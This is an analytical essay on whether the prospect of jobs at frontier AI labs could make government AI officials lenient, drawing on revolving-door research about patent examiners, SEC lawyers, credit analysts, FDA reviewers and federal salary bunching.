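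The rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. A US president fills about 4,000 political posts, and the 36 people at OpenAI and Anthropic equal less than 1 per cent of that number, but most of those posts have nothing to do with AI. If only 150 officials worked closely on AI, and 20 of the 36 were among them, the rate would be 13 per cent. Those last two counts are invented, but a researcher could replace them with real ones by going through old staff directories.

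The total of more than 100 is also a poor measure of jobs at frontier labs, because the Revolving Door Project defines the industry broadly enough to include even lobby groups. That definition makes sense for a group worried about the industry's political power. But for an official who regulates OpenAI, a job at a consulting firm with some AI clients is more like an alternative to a frontier lab job than an example of one.

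Many people on the list had also lost their posts when the presidency changed hands. The group acknowledges that attacks on the civil service may have pushed out some career officials who had planned to stay, but argues that they could have taken jobs outside AI. That is a fair criticism of where they chose to work, but it doesn't show that people who were forced out had been hoping for a lab job while in office.

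Most of its examples are people who know how government policy or purchasing works. Katrina Mulligan, who held a senior post at the Defense Department, now runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer, formerly at the Department of Homeland Security, leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. The group selected people for seniority, so it would probably have missed a junior model tester. Its count is therefore some evidence about the prospects of policy advisers, but very little about those of testers.

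Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* has a much better design because it starts from the job the official held. It followed 27 former chief AI officers, who oversaw how individual federal agencies use AI, and found that the post mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. This is some evidence against the idea that any senior AI job in government leads to a new career at a lab.

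There are three reasons not to give it too much weight. Chief AI officers mostly oversee their own agency's use of AI, so labs may want them less than they want people who test models or write national policy. The sample is also small. Even if none of the 27 had joined a lab, the true rate for such officers could plausibly be as high as one in ten. Finally, an officer who came from industry and went back to it would count as continuing an existing career, although the hope of going back could have affected their decisions.

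By October 2026, Anthropic had also appointed at least two former Trump officials and OpenAI at least three, according to Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the labs' efforts to build ties in Washington. The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026) reported that OpenAI's hires that year included Dean Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

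Some of these appointments are weak evidence about serving officials. Chris Liddell, who joined Anthropic's board in February, was deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term and had earlier been a senior executive at Microsoft and General Motors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). He had left the White House five years before he joined the board, and few officials can expect a board seat.

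Two more recent and more relevant hires came from the two White House offices that may take over some of CAISI's senior staff. Sihao Huang, who had led the AI team at the White House science office, joined Anthropic in September to work on its computing strategy. Thomas Lind, who had handled AI policy for the National Cyber Director, joined OpenAI's national security policy team. Eastmoney reported both moves. Their former colleagues now know that OpenAI and Anthropic hire people like them, and that they can move without waiting for a change of president. That probably raises their estimate of their own chances of being hired, whatever the true rate is.

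Cost is unlikely to stop a lab from hiring many more former officials if it thinks they are useful. If Anthropic paid each of the 14 Biden officials its average compensation cost, the total would be about $18 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to Kabir.

### A worked estimate

Because the incentive depends on how much leniency changes the chance of an offer, the calculation for a single lenient act is:

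Net gain = (rise in the chance of an offer × V) − (chance of being found out × loss if found out)

Every figure in the table below is an assumption. V covers four years, includes shares, and ignores tax. The loss from being found out is $2 million in every case, to reflect a ruined reputation and lower earnings for the rest of a career. The chance of being found out is 5 per cent in the low cases, 2 per cent in the middle cases and 0.5 per cent in the high cases, where "low" and "high" refer to the strength of the incentive.

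| Official and case | Lab job, per year | Next best job, per year | V over four years | Rise in chance of an offer | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester, low | $600,000 | $450,000 | $0.6m | 0.5 points | $3,000 | $100,000 | −$97,000 |
| Tester, middle | $1.2m | $300,000 | $3.6m | 2 points | $72,000 | $40,000 | $32,000 |
| Tester, high | $2m | $200,000 | $7.2m | 5 points | $360,000 | $10,000 | $350,000 |
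| Policy adviser, low | $350,000 | $300,000 | $0.2m | 1 point | $2,000 | $100,000 | −$98,000 |
| Policy adviser, middle | $700,000 | $300,000 | $1.6m | 3 points | $48,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| Policy adviser, high | $1.5m | $200,000 | $5.2m | 10 points | $520,000 | $10,000 | $510,000 |

In the middle case, a lab would pay a tester $900,000 a year more than her next best job, or $3.6 million over four years. Softening a report raises her chance of an offer by two percentage points, which is worth $72,000 on average. It also carries a 2 per cent chance of losing $2 million, an average loss of $40,000, so she gains $32,000 on average.

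If she already had a 20 per cent chance of the job, again an assumption, her prospect would be worth $720,000 in total. But she would keep most of that even if she wrote the blunter report, so treating the whole amount as the size of the temptation exaggerates it, in this example by a factor of ten.

The adviser in the middle case has less to gain from a lab job than the tester, because she would probably earn less there. But one of her decisions could be worth far more to a lab, so the table gives leniency a larger effect on her chance of being hired. If leniency raises that chance by only two percentage points, her expected gain falls to $32,000 and no longer covers the cost.

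The result depends heavily on the chance of being caught. The middle tester breaks even if that chance is 3.6 per cent. Hiding a dangerous test result could easily be riskier than that, since colleagues and the lab might know about it, but choosing the milder of two defensible wordings has almost no risk. Officials who respond to this incentive are therefore likely to prefer small favours that they can justify, which are also the hardest for investigators to spot.

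The table leaves out conscience. $32,000 may be far too little to make a tester who takes pride in her work write something she thinks is misleading. It could still influence her if she has persuaded herself that both wordings are equally accurate. If labs prefer strict testers, a two-point penalty for leniency would instead cost the middle tester $72,000, on top of the risk of being found out.

The pay data make the claim plausible, because V could be in the millions for some officials. But even better salary figures wouldn't settle it, because the sign of the result depends on how labs treat lenient officials and how likely those officials are to be caught.

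### What money leaves out

Some officials would not work at a frontier lab for any salary. V may be negative for people who think the labs are endangering the public, and such people are probably more common in a safety testing body than in the general population. Irving, for instance, joined UK AISI after leading teams at two labs. Testers with similar options have already accepted lower pay for work they believe in, so a calculation based only on salaries would overstate how much they want to go back.

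A sense of mission can also make the incentive stronger. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An official who believes that might want to work there even if it paid no more than the government. She might also be quicker to give the company the benefit of the doubt, although admiration alone could explain that.

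Influence is probably a large part of the attraction for policy advisers. Michelle Nie Duncan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told reporters that officials who want to shape how society governs AI can often have more influence inside a lab than in government. She also expects many people to see the companies' stock market listings as a chance to take part in something historic, as Eastmoney reported. If she is right, an adviser could want a lab job very much even if it offered only a modest raise, and the middle case in the table would understate V.

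Status is harder to value, and it may depend on the official's social circle. A job at a famous lab might impress an engineer's friends in San Francisco but damage a congressional aide's standing with colleagues who distrust the industry. The political damage can also last. The Revolving Door Project wants a future Democratic administration to keep people who went to AI companies out of senior posts, so an adviser who hopes to return to government has to weigh that risk against the lab's offer.

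A lab has less influence over an official who could work for other employers. More than half of the people on the Revolving Door Project's list went somewhere other than OpenAI or Anthropic, and an official with several good options loses little by offending one company. Other labs protect her in the same way only if they don't all object to the same conduct.

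## Comparing how officials treat their later employers

The money they could earn at a lab gives some officials a reason to go easy on it, but finding out whether they do requires studying their decisions. No one has done this on a large scale for AI bodies, which are too new and publish too little. Older agencies make thousands of decisions about firms that often hire their staff, and several researchers have linked those decisions to officials' later careers.

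### What a count of moves leaves out

The simplest studies look only at careers. In September 2016 two doctors, Vinay Prasad and Jeffrey Bien, published a study of what became of 55 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewers who had worked on approvals of cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. Fifteen of them later worked or consulted for the drug industry, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. *FDA and the Public Interest* (Mezher 2016) notes that Prasad and Bien couldn't find out where eight of the reviewers were working, so the true number may be higher.

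Prasad worries that reviewers who hope to join the industry may give companies the benefit of the doubt. Cancer reviewers have wide discretion because many trials measure something indirect, such as whether a tumour shrinks, and the reviewer has to judge whether that is good enough. Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, told KFF Health News that this worry overstates a reviewer's power. So many people look at each decision, he said, that one person would find it very hard to do something improper unnoticed.

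Like the Revolving Door Project's count, this one can't settle the matter, because it would still be 15 out of 55 if all 15 had been stricter than their colleagues. The FDA also keeps its denials secret, so Prasad and Bien could trace only people who had reviewed approved drugs. According to The Scientist's *Q&A*, the analysis found no impropriety, but it had not looked at how anyone reviewed a drug.

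### The same official, different firms

A better study has to look at decisions. A stronger design is to compare many decisions by the same official, to see whether she treated the firm that later hired her better than she treated other firms. Comparing officials who left for industry with those who stayed isn't enough, because the leavers may be more ambitious or may handle different work. The investigator also has to check how other officials treated the hiring firm, because it may submit better work than other firms do.

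Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patent office grants 63 per cent of all applications. One examiner grants 70 per cent, which is 7 points above the average, and one firm succeeds with 68 per cent of its applications, which is 5 points above it. If the examiner treats this firm as she treats other applicants, she should grant about 63 + 7 + 5 = 75 per cent of its applications. If she actually grants 84 per cent and the firm later hires her, the investigator has 9 extra points to explain.

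Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) made this comparison in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, which they revised in 2024. They used just over a million applications that the US Patent and Trademark Office decided between late 2001 and the end of 2015. For each one, they knew who had examined it, which firm had filed it and whether the office had granted a patent. They used lists of licensed patent practitioners to see which examiners had left and where they had gone.

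Patent examiners have a lot of discretion. A supervisor has to approve a junior examiner's decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a formality. Examiners also have good reason to leave. In 2024, an examiner with two years' experience typically earned between $75,000 and $104,000, while a patent attorney outside government could start on as much as $160,000.

Nearly all the examiners who became practitioners joined law firms, which file applications on behalf of inventors. Each letter from the patent office has a cover sheet that lists the examiner and the law firm, but not the inventor's company. When the office wrote about Google's 1998 application for PageRank, its method of ranking web pages, the sheet listed a Virginia law firm called Harrity & Snyder. An examiner therefore knows which possible employer she is dealing with, and the firm knows which examiner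 made the decision.

The comparison is more convincing because the office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random within each specialist technology unit. If examiners could choose their applications, one could pick the easiest from a firm she liked, and the firm's success rate would rise even though she had not lowered her standards.

Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate. The low end comes from the strictest estimate, which adjusts for how often each examiner usually grants patents and how often each firm usually gets them.

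This estimate is less precise than a sample of a million applications suggests. When Tabakovic and Wollmann leave out the applications filed by an examiner's own later employer, their sample shrinks by only 171. The main result therefore seems to rest on fewer than 200 decisions, with the rest of the data providing a baseline. Allowing for the margin of error, the lowest estimate ranges from about 3 to 14 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

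### What else could explain the extra patents

Tabakovic and Wollmann set out the problem of interpretation with a short equation:

y = θx + η + ε

Here y is how much protection the examiner gives a firm, and x is how much she wants to work there. The other two terms add up to how much protection she thinks the firm deserves. If θ is above zero, wanting the job makes her more generous. The difficulty is η, the part of her opinion that may be correlated with wanting the job. An examiner who admires a firm's work might grant its applications and later apply to work there, even if θ is zero.

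The later employers do not seem to have sent these examiners better applications. Patents that examiners granted to their later employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from other patents (19 to 24 per cent if the model's coefficients are converted exactly rather than read directly as percentages). Citations are a common but rough measure of a patent's quality, and one would expect unusually good applications to receive more of them.

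Examiners also granted broader patents to the firms that later hired them. A patent's claims define what it covers, and a strict examiner makes the firm narrow them by adding qualifying words. Examination added about 65 words on average to the shortest independent claim, but 11.5 to 13.9 fewer when the firm later hired the examiner. Tabakovic and Wollmann put less weight on this result because the data on claims contain errors they could not correct.

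Another possibility is that the examiner and the firm got on well. To test this, the researchers looked at firms that never hired the examiner but might have done. People care a lot about where they work, so an examiner who took a job in Chicago had probably considered other Chicago firms. Grant rates were 6.2 to 11 per cent higher for firms in the same ZIP code as the later employer. The effect was smaller for firms elsewhere in the same city, and one of the four estimates there was too small to distinguish from zero. A personal bond with the later employer can't explain why an examiner was also generous to nearby firms. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers call this test somewhat stronger evidence than the main one.

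In the hiring-cycle test, examiners' extra generosity toward later employers averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. A fixed preference for a firm doesn't explain the difference, since it should have made an examiner about as generous in a recession as in a boom. A general softening in good times doesn't explain it either, because the comparison allows for how departing examiners as a group behaved each year. The estimate for any one year rests on only a dozen or so decisions about later employers. The version of the test that uses nearby firms has more data and shows a clearer pattern.

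The alma mater test addresses the possibility that examiners' grants to a firm make them want to work there, even if the hope of a job played no part in the grants. An examiner might by chance receive several excellent applications from one firm, grant them, and then decide she would like to work there. Her grants can't have influenced her choice of university, because she studied there before she examined anything. Examiners tended to find jobs near where they had studied, and those who later left were more generous to firms closer to their old universities.

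Affection for home could produce the same pattern. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes a study by Jess and Kimberly Cornaggia and Ryan Israelsen in which municipal bond analysts gave higher ratings to borrowers in their home states. Analysts who had moved away were more lenient than those who had stayed, and Kimberly Cornaggia thinks this was because they had happy memories of the place. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not favour firms near their universities. That counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the people who move back home may be the ones who were fondest of it.

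These tests make it hard to believe that the whole pattern comes from something other than the prospect of a job. They don't show that anyone made a deal, and Tabakovic and Wollmann think a social norm would be enough to produce the pattern.

They also warn that their results alone don't justify restricting where officials may work after they leave. A ban could put talented people off joining the patent office. It could also remove a reason to work hard, and they can't use their data to weigh that loss against the gain from less favouritism.

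### Stricter lawyers at the SEC

The securities study by deHaan and colleagues suggests the opposite. It covers 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases the SEC brought between 1990 and 2007 against companies accused of misstating their accounts. By 2011, when data collection ended, 31 per cent of them had left for private law firms.

Strictness is harder to measure in a lawsuit than in a patent decision. The SEC settled 93 per cent of the cases, and a settlement can give the agency anything from almost nothing to everything it asked for. deHaan and colleagues therefore measured how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. Charging a chief executive takes more work and risks making an enemy who could damage the SEC lawyer's career.

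The lawyers who left for law firms were not much stricter as a group. They collected more money in cases where the SEC collected any, but did no better or worse on the other two measures. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. deHaan and colleagues scored each firm by how many of the cases in their sample it had defended. A one-point rise in that score was associated with 28 per cent more money collected, a 6.8 per cent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive, though the last result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

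This supports the human-capital hypothesis, because the lawyers whose SEC experience mattered most to their new employers had the toughest records. Able lawyers might simply both win harsher penalties and get better jobs, but the results held up when deHaan and colleagues took account of each lawyer's education and experience and estimated how likely each was to leave. They add that whether the tough records came from ability or effort isn't necessarily relevant to policy, since the public gets tough enforcement either way. But it matters for the future-job incentive, because if these lawyers would have been just as strict with no prospect of leaving, the prospect had no effect on them.

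Particular groups showed some signs of rent-seeking. Among lawyers who went on to specialist defence firms, those based in Washington were less likely to have criminal proceedings attached to their cases. They were closer to the SEC's leadership, so they may have had more to gain from building connections. Lawyers in their last year at the agency were also less likely to charge the chief executive. But only 15 of the departing lawyers had cases both in their last year and earlier, and those 15 showed no clear change.

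The SEC also collected less money when the defendant's law firms employed more former SEC lawyers. That could reflect the influence of people who had already left, which is a different problem from the prospect of a later job influencing current officials. None of these signs appeared on all three measures, and deHaan and colleagues made more than a dozen comparisons, so one or two could easily be due to chance.

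A larger limitation is that none of the lawyers joined a law firm he had prosecuted a case against, so deHaan and colleagues could not test whether a lawyer had gone easy on his later employer. They compare how strict the lawyers were in general, which leaves open whether a lawyer would do a favour for a particular firm.

They also couldn't see the cases that the SEC never brought, because the agency doesn't reveal which investigations it drops. Dropping one is the biggest favour a lawyer could do a company. As an indirect check, they looked at scandals that the press had covered heavily, which the SEC would have found hard to ignore. If lawyers usually did favours by dropping cases, those lawyers might have had to seek milder penalties here instead, but the penalties were no milder. This is only mildly reassuring, since a lawyer who wanted to help a company would probably be most careful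 when reporters were watching. deHaan told Chicago Booth that the strict lawyers might have picked the cases that looked easiest to win, or decided against prosecuting certain companies.

### Accurate in general, soft on one employer

Credit analysts show how both hypotheses can be partly right about the same people. They work for private rating agencies, where they judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Many later join the companies they rated or the banks that sold the debt.

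Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared analysts' ratings of their later employers with other agencies' ratings of the same firms. The other agencies' analysts were not about to join those firms, so their ratings roughly indicate what an unbiased analyst would have given. The departing analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they left, and there was no evidence that they did the same for other firms. Chicago Booth puts the average inflation at 0.18 to 0.23 notches (steps on the rating scale), a modest bias of roughly one extra notch for every five ratings.

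Kempf (2019) found more mixed results in *The Job Rating Game*, which follows 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings of securitised debt, which bundles many loans together, from 2000 to 2009. She measured accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected each rating. A separate team made those corrections, so analysts could not protect their own records.

An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than others rating similar products was 78 per cent more likely to be hired by a prestigious investment bank that sold such debt, an increase of 5.5 percentage points. Being optimistic in general didn't help, but being optimistic about one bank's deals raised the chance of a job at that bank.

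This comes close to measuring the slope that determines which way the incentive pushes, and the answer depends on the employer. Accurate analysts were more likely to be hired by banks overall, but analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's deals were also more likely to be hired by that bank. An analyst who knew this could be careful with most ratings and generous to the bank she hoped to join, and her overall record would still look excellent. But the link between optimism and hiring doesn't show that she was trying to please anyone, because the bank may have preferred people who honestly thought well of its deals.

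ProMarket, writing about an earlier version of the study, reported that analysts' ratings of their future employers got worse only in the year before they left. Kempf told Chicago Booth that analysts rarely rated a soon-to-be employer, and that the benefits of the revolving door may outweigh the costs. She also used swings in bank hiring to argue that the prospect of a job made analysts more careful.

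The same article describes a study by Ben Lourie of equity analysts, who advise investors on shares. In the year before leaving to join a company, analysts made more favourable forecasts about it, and some downgraded its competitors. Lourie doesn't think this proves an exchange of favours, because a company interviewing an analyst knows what she has written about it and would be unlikely to hire someone with a low opinion of it.

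In government, the split may be between junior and senior staff. Yang's dissertation, *The FDA Revolving Door* (2023), links 724 FDA reviewers to 1,121 drug applications from 2009 to 2019. Unlike the count of 15 reviewers, it examines how reviewers behaved. About a fifth of the 724 reviewers later joined drug companies that had applications before the agency in those years. These reviewers were no more likely than others to approve a drug on the first attempt. But drugs approved by senior staff who later left had more reports of harmful effects after reaching the market, while junior staff who later left spent longer on their reviews.

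Yang argues that each group used the signal it could most easily send. Senior reviewers have little time but have the authority to approve a drug without much scrutiny. Junior reviewers have less authority, so they can impress a company mainly by being thorough. This fits her results, but both measures have other possible explanations. Reports of harm also depend on how many people take a drug and how ill they are, and a long review may be careful or just slow. This problem is common in research on the FDA. RAPS (2026), a news service for regulatory professionals, described a review of 15 studies of non-clinical influences on the agency's decisions. Two-thirds of the studies used speed of approval as a proxy for quality.

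The effect of seniority varies. Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, traced the careers of senior federal regulators and found stricter enforcement among those who moved between government and industry. Some of those regulators had come to government from industry, so the study doesn't cleanly test the effect of hoping for a future job.

### Why examiners and SEC lawyers differ

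Wollmann has suggested that the results depend on whether an agency is private. A rating agency could go out of business if companies stopped buying its reports, whereas a government office faces no such pressure. That might help explain why Kempf's analysts were so accurate, but it can't explain the difference between patent examiners and SEC lawyers, who all worked for the government.

The findings differ partly because the studies make different comparisons. The patent study compares how an examiner treated her later employer with how she treated other firms, while the securities study compares how strict lawyers who left were with how strict those who stayed were. An official can be stricter than her colleagues and still favour her later employer. Patents from examiners who later left received 6 to 9 per cent more citations than their colleagues' patents, after Tabakovic and Wollmann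 set aside the effect of later employers. Judged by citations, these examiners made better decisions than their colleagues in general, but worse ones when a possible employer had filed the application.

The employer's stake in the decision also matters. A patent law firm wants the grant because it justifies the fees the firm charges its client. The law firms that hired SEC lawyers had not faced those lawyers in court, so the lawyers' severity had not hurt them and may even have brought them business.

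SEC lawsuits also attract more attention than patent grants. The lawsuits are public and often in the news, so an SEC lawyer can point to a large penalty when she applies for a job. Hardly anyone outside the law firm notices an ordinary patent grant, and if the patent is weak, nobody may ever find out. A patent examiner therefore risks less than an SEC lawyer by being lenient, and gains less of a reputation by being strict.

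Finally, the two kinds of firm hire for different skills. A defence firm wants someone who knows how the SEC builds a case, and an SEC lawyer who has built strong cases has shown that she does. A patent firm wants someone who can get applications approved, and an examiner doesn't obviously show that skill by rejecting a lot of them.

All these explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them against one another. The two agencies differ in many ways, so it is easy to find a reason for the difference after seeing the results.

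### Where AI officials fit

None of these studies includes officials who work on AI. How far the results carry over depends on how similar the jobs are.

| AI officials | Closest setting | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model testers | Credit analysts in the work they do, patent examiners in who benefits | They test few models, work in teams, and face no separate unit that corrects their ratings |
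| Defence and civilian buyers | Patent examiners | Nobody assigns bids at random, and a losing rival has a reason to complain |
| Export-control officials | Patent examiners, for routine licences | Political leaders can take over the biggest decisions |
| EU AI Office staff | SEC lawyers | A lab they investigate could hire them directly, and their superiors decide on fines |
| White House advisers | Senior FDA staff | Their main decisions are rare, and several people share them |
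| Downing Street advisers and legislators' aides | None | They mostly shape policy for the whole sector |

Model testers are the most important case and the hardest to classify. Like a credit analyst, a tester makes a technical judgement that later events may prove right or wrong. A lab that wants good evaluators should value accuracy, as the investment banks did. But Moody's systematically corrected its analysts' ratings, which gave employers a record to check. A tester's accuracy is harder to judge, because if she calls a model's dangerous abilities "limited" and nothing bad happens, she may have been right or lucky.

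In other respects she is more like a patent examiner. The lab gains directly from a mild report, and its staff probably know who ran the tests. If the government doesn't publish the results, the lab may be the only outsider to see her work. These conditions encourage her to be lenient, at least in how she words her conclusions. She has less freedom than an examiner, though, because other testers work on the same model and could object if she played down a result.

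The SEC study is less reassuring about testers than it first seems. Its lawyers had hundreds of law firms to choose from, and none joined a firm he had prosecuted a case against. Joining a lab whose models she has tested would be ordinary for a tester, because there are only a handful of frontier labs and she will find it hard to avoid those she has tested if she wants to work at one.

Like patent examiners, government buyers and export-control officials make decisions about named companies, and a company that benefits could later hire them. The patent results are a reason to look for small favours in routine work, such as a generous score for a bid or a lenient reading of a licence application. They provide little evidence about a decision like the June letter to Anthropic, which the Commerce Secretary wrote himself.

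EU AI Office staff resemble SEC lawyers because they gather evidence that can lead to a public penalty. A tough record might help them get a job at a law firm that defends AI companies, but the securities study is a poor guide to how they would treat a lab they are investigating and hope to join.

There is even less evidence about advisers and aides. Senior FDA staff approve many drugs, so a researcher can compare their decisions, but a White House adviser may help decide on only a few releases a year. If an aide raises a threshold in a single bill, the researcher has no other decision to compare it with. deHaan and colleagues exclude rule-making from their study.

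## Observing what happens when leaving becomes more or less valuable

The studies of patent examiners and SEC lawyers look back at what people who left had done in office, so they can't fully rule out that those people always saw things differently from their colleagues.

A second design uses an event that changes what an outside job is worth to some officials but not to others, such as a new restriction on leaving. If the affected officials then become stricter or more lenient, an outlook they had all along can't explain the change. In the earlier formula, the event changes V, and the officials' response shows the slope of p. If the outside job loses value, officials who think leniency helps them get hired should become stricter, and those who think strictness helps should become more lenient.

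Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new rule makes it harder for senior testers to work for a lab but doesn't affect junior ones. Senior testers go from spending 9 days on each model to 9.8, and junior testers go from 9 to 9.2. Something else probably explains the 0.2 days that both groups added, which leaves 0.6 days that the rule may have caused. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and that the rule didn't alter who was in each group. The patent study similarly compared weak and strong hiring years, although a boom changes a lot besides job prospects.

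### A salary threshold in federal law

*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao 2023) uses a rule that allows this kind of test across the federal government. Section 207 of the US criminal code bars senior officials, for one year after they leave, from contacting their old agency to influence it on someone else's behalf and from representing or advising foreign entities. Officials count as senior if their base salary, excluding bonuses and the supplement for expensive areas, reaches 86.5 per cent of level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for high-ranking appointees. That threshold was $172,400 in 2021.

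The restriction still lets people change jobs. A former SEC lawyer who had earned more than the threshold could join a defence firm the next day, advise its clients behind the scenes and lobby Congress about the SEC. But for a year she couldn't write to the SEC for a client or sit in on a meeting with its staff. Someone who hopes to contact the SEC for clients soon after leaving therefore has a reason to keep her salary just below the threshold.

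In the simplest version of the model, the largest share of her salary that she would give up to do so is:

λθτ ÷ (r − μ)

Here λ is the yearly chance of an outside offer, θ is how attractive the outside job is relative to her government pay, and τ is the fraction of her outside earnings that the restriction would cost her. The discount rate is r, and μ is the growth rate of her pay. With invented values of 10 per cent for λ, 1.2 for θ, 3 per cent for τ and 6 per cent for r − μ, she would give up as much as 6 per cent of her salary, or about $10,300 at the 2021 threshold, to avoid the restriction. The job itself could be worth far more to her than the restriction would cost, so Kalmenovitz and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound on the strength of the incentive.

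They obtained federal payroll data for 2004 to 2021 through freedom of information requests. The 22 million employees described in their abstract are yearly records, so someone who worked for ten years is counted ten times. For each agency, they counted the employees in each $1,000 salary band. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts in bands away from the threshold to estimate how many people would have been near it without the restriction. If officials avoid crossing the threshold, there should be more people than estimated just below it and fewer just above, a pattern called bunching. The estimate allows for the clusters that normally occur at the top of each pay grade.

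Salaries bunched just below the threshold at 33 of the 166 agencies. Only two agencies showed the same pattern when the researchers tested a false threshold $20,000 lower, so chance is unlikely to explain the bunching. At the 33 agencies, the most an employee would give up to stay below the threshold averaged $6,388 a year, or 7.4 per cent of the average salary.

The headline result, that 49 per cent of staff at these agencies respond to the incentive, applies only to people with salaries near the threshold, not to colleagues who earn far less. The figure is the share of people missing from the narrow band just above the threshold, compared with the number the curve predicts. Only 4.3 per cent of trackable employees at these agencies ever earned a salary in the $5,000 range just below the threshold. The estimates for single agencies are also very imprecise. For the Commerce Department, which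 houses CAISI, the estimate is 100 per cent, with a standard error of about 50 percentage points.

The best evidence that people bunch deliberately comes from the SEC, which was exempt from the restriction until 2014. Its staff bunched only after the exemption ended. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave 25 agencies many new financial rules to write, which presumably made their staff more attractive to industry. Employees at those agencies then became 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to have a salary just below the threshold.

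The people who bunched received nearly 30 per cent more promotions than others whose pay came near the threshold, and larger bonuses, so they weren't weak performers stuck at the same grade. But their promotions and raises slowed as they approached the threshold. They were also more likely to leave government. Among those who left, they were more than twice as likely as average to register as lobbyists, although fewer than one in 200 did so.

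Bunching was concentrated at agencies with a lot of independence, including several financial regulators. These agencies were more likely to have the power to write rules without White House review and to sue without going through the Justice Department. They attracted about $9.6 million of lobbying a year on average, compared with $6.6 million at other agencies, and the industries that lobbied them paid about 10 per cent more. Kalmenovitz and colleagues don't claim to know whether independence encourages bunching or the other way round.

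The FDA is among the agencies without clear bunching, even though Yang found that about a fifth of the FDA reviewers in her study later joined drug companies. A lack of bunching is therefore weak evidence that staff don't want industry jobs. A scientist who wants a research job may not care much that she can't contact her old agency for a year.

### From bunching to leniency

Kalmenovitz and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the officials who value outside jobs are also more lenient.

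Kalmenovitz and colleagues first compare agencies with and without bunching. Those with bunching had about 15 per cent fewer active paperwork regulations, and complying with their rules took 2.1 million fewer hours a month. This is weak evidence of leniency, because the comparison has no controls and the agencies without bunching include the Social Security Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which do very different work from a financial regulator. In an earlier draft, they acknowledged that bunching isn't randomly assigned across agencies and that whatever causes it could also reduce regulation.

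The SEC comparison is much better. From 2014, lawyers who earned more than the threshold had less to gain from an outside job, while those just below it were unaffected. The study followed 609 enforcement lawyers with salaries within $5,000 of the threshold between 2010 and 2017. Before the change, the two groups were about equally likely to file a case in a given year. Afterwards, the gap widened by 35 percentage points, with the lawyers above the threshold filing more, after controlling for office, year and experience. Contested cases rose similarly, but there was no clear change in settled ones.

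As the rent-seeking hypothesis predicts, the officials with less to gain from industry became relatively stricter. This appears to conflict with deHaan and colleagues' finding that SEC lawyers who joined specialist defence firms had tougher records. Both results could be right if able lawyers win more cases and get better jobs, while the prospect of those jobs makes each lawyer a little softer than she would otherwise be.

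However, the bunching that makes the SEC a good place to look also undermines the comparison. The share of these lawyers below the threshold rose from 64 per cent before the change to 94 per cent after it. The few who stayed above it remained subject to the restriction, perhaps because they planned to spend their careers at the SEC, and such lawyers might always have filed more cases. The regression compares lawyers in the same office and year, but it doesn't isolate how each lawyer changed. The percentages also imply that the result depends on only about 55 yearly records of lawyers above the threshold after 2014.

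It is also unclear which group changed. Kalmenovitz and colleagues describe the result as an increase in enforcement by the restricted lawyers. But in their simplest regression, which has no controls, the rate fell by 40 points among lawyers below the threshold, who weren't restricted, and barely changed among those above it. The lawyers below may have filed fewer cases each because there were more of them. The gap remains after adjusting for this, but a fall in the unrestricted group is less convincing than a rise in the restricted group would have been.

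### Simulating tighter and looser rules

The researchers then use a model to estimate what would happen under other rules. In the model, an official chooses how lenient to be. Leniency raises her pay in a later industry job but risks discovery by a watchdog. The table gives the average results for 32 of the agencies with bunching.

| Simulated change | Leniency | People willing to work in government | Pay officials would give up to stay below the threshold |
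|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction lasts two years instead of one | −0.5% | −0.13% | +99% |
| No restriction | +1.7% | +0.18% | −100% |
| Cost of being lenient doubles | −50.2% | −4.1% | −50% |

The model can't be used to test whether officials are lenient toward industry to win jobs there, because it is built on the assumption that leniency raises their outside pay. If employers rewarded strictness instead, a longer restriction would weaken an official's reason to be strict.

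The restriction has little effect in the model because it lasts only a year out of a long career and officials can avoid it by keeping their pay below the threshold. So the 1.7 per cent figure means that this restriction does little to change the prospect of an industry job, not that the prospect has little effect on conduct. A longer restriction even makes officials at some agencies, including the SEC and the Commerce Department, slightly more lenient, because those who give up pay to avoid it have more reason to make the sacrifice worthwhile.

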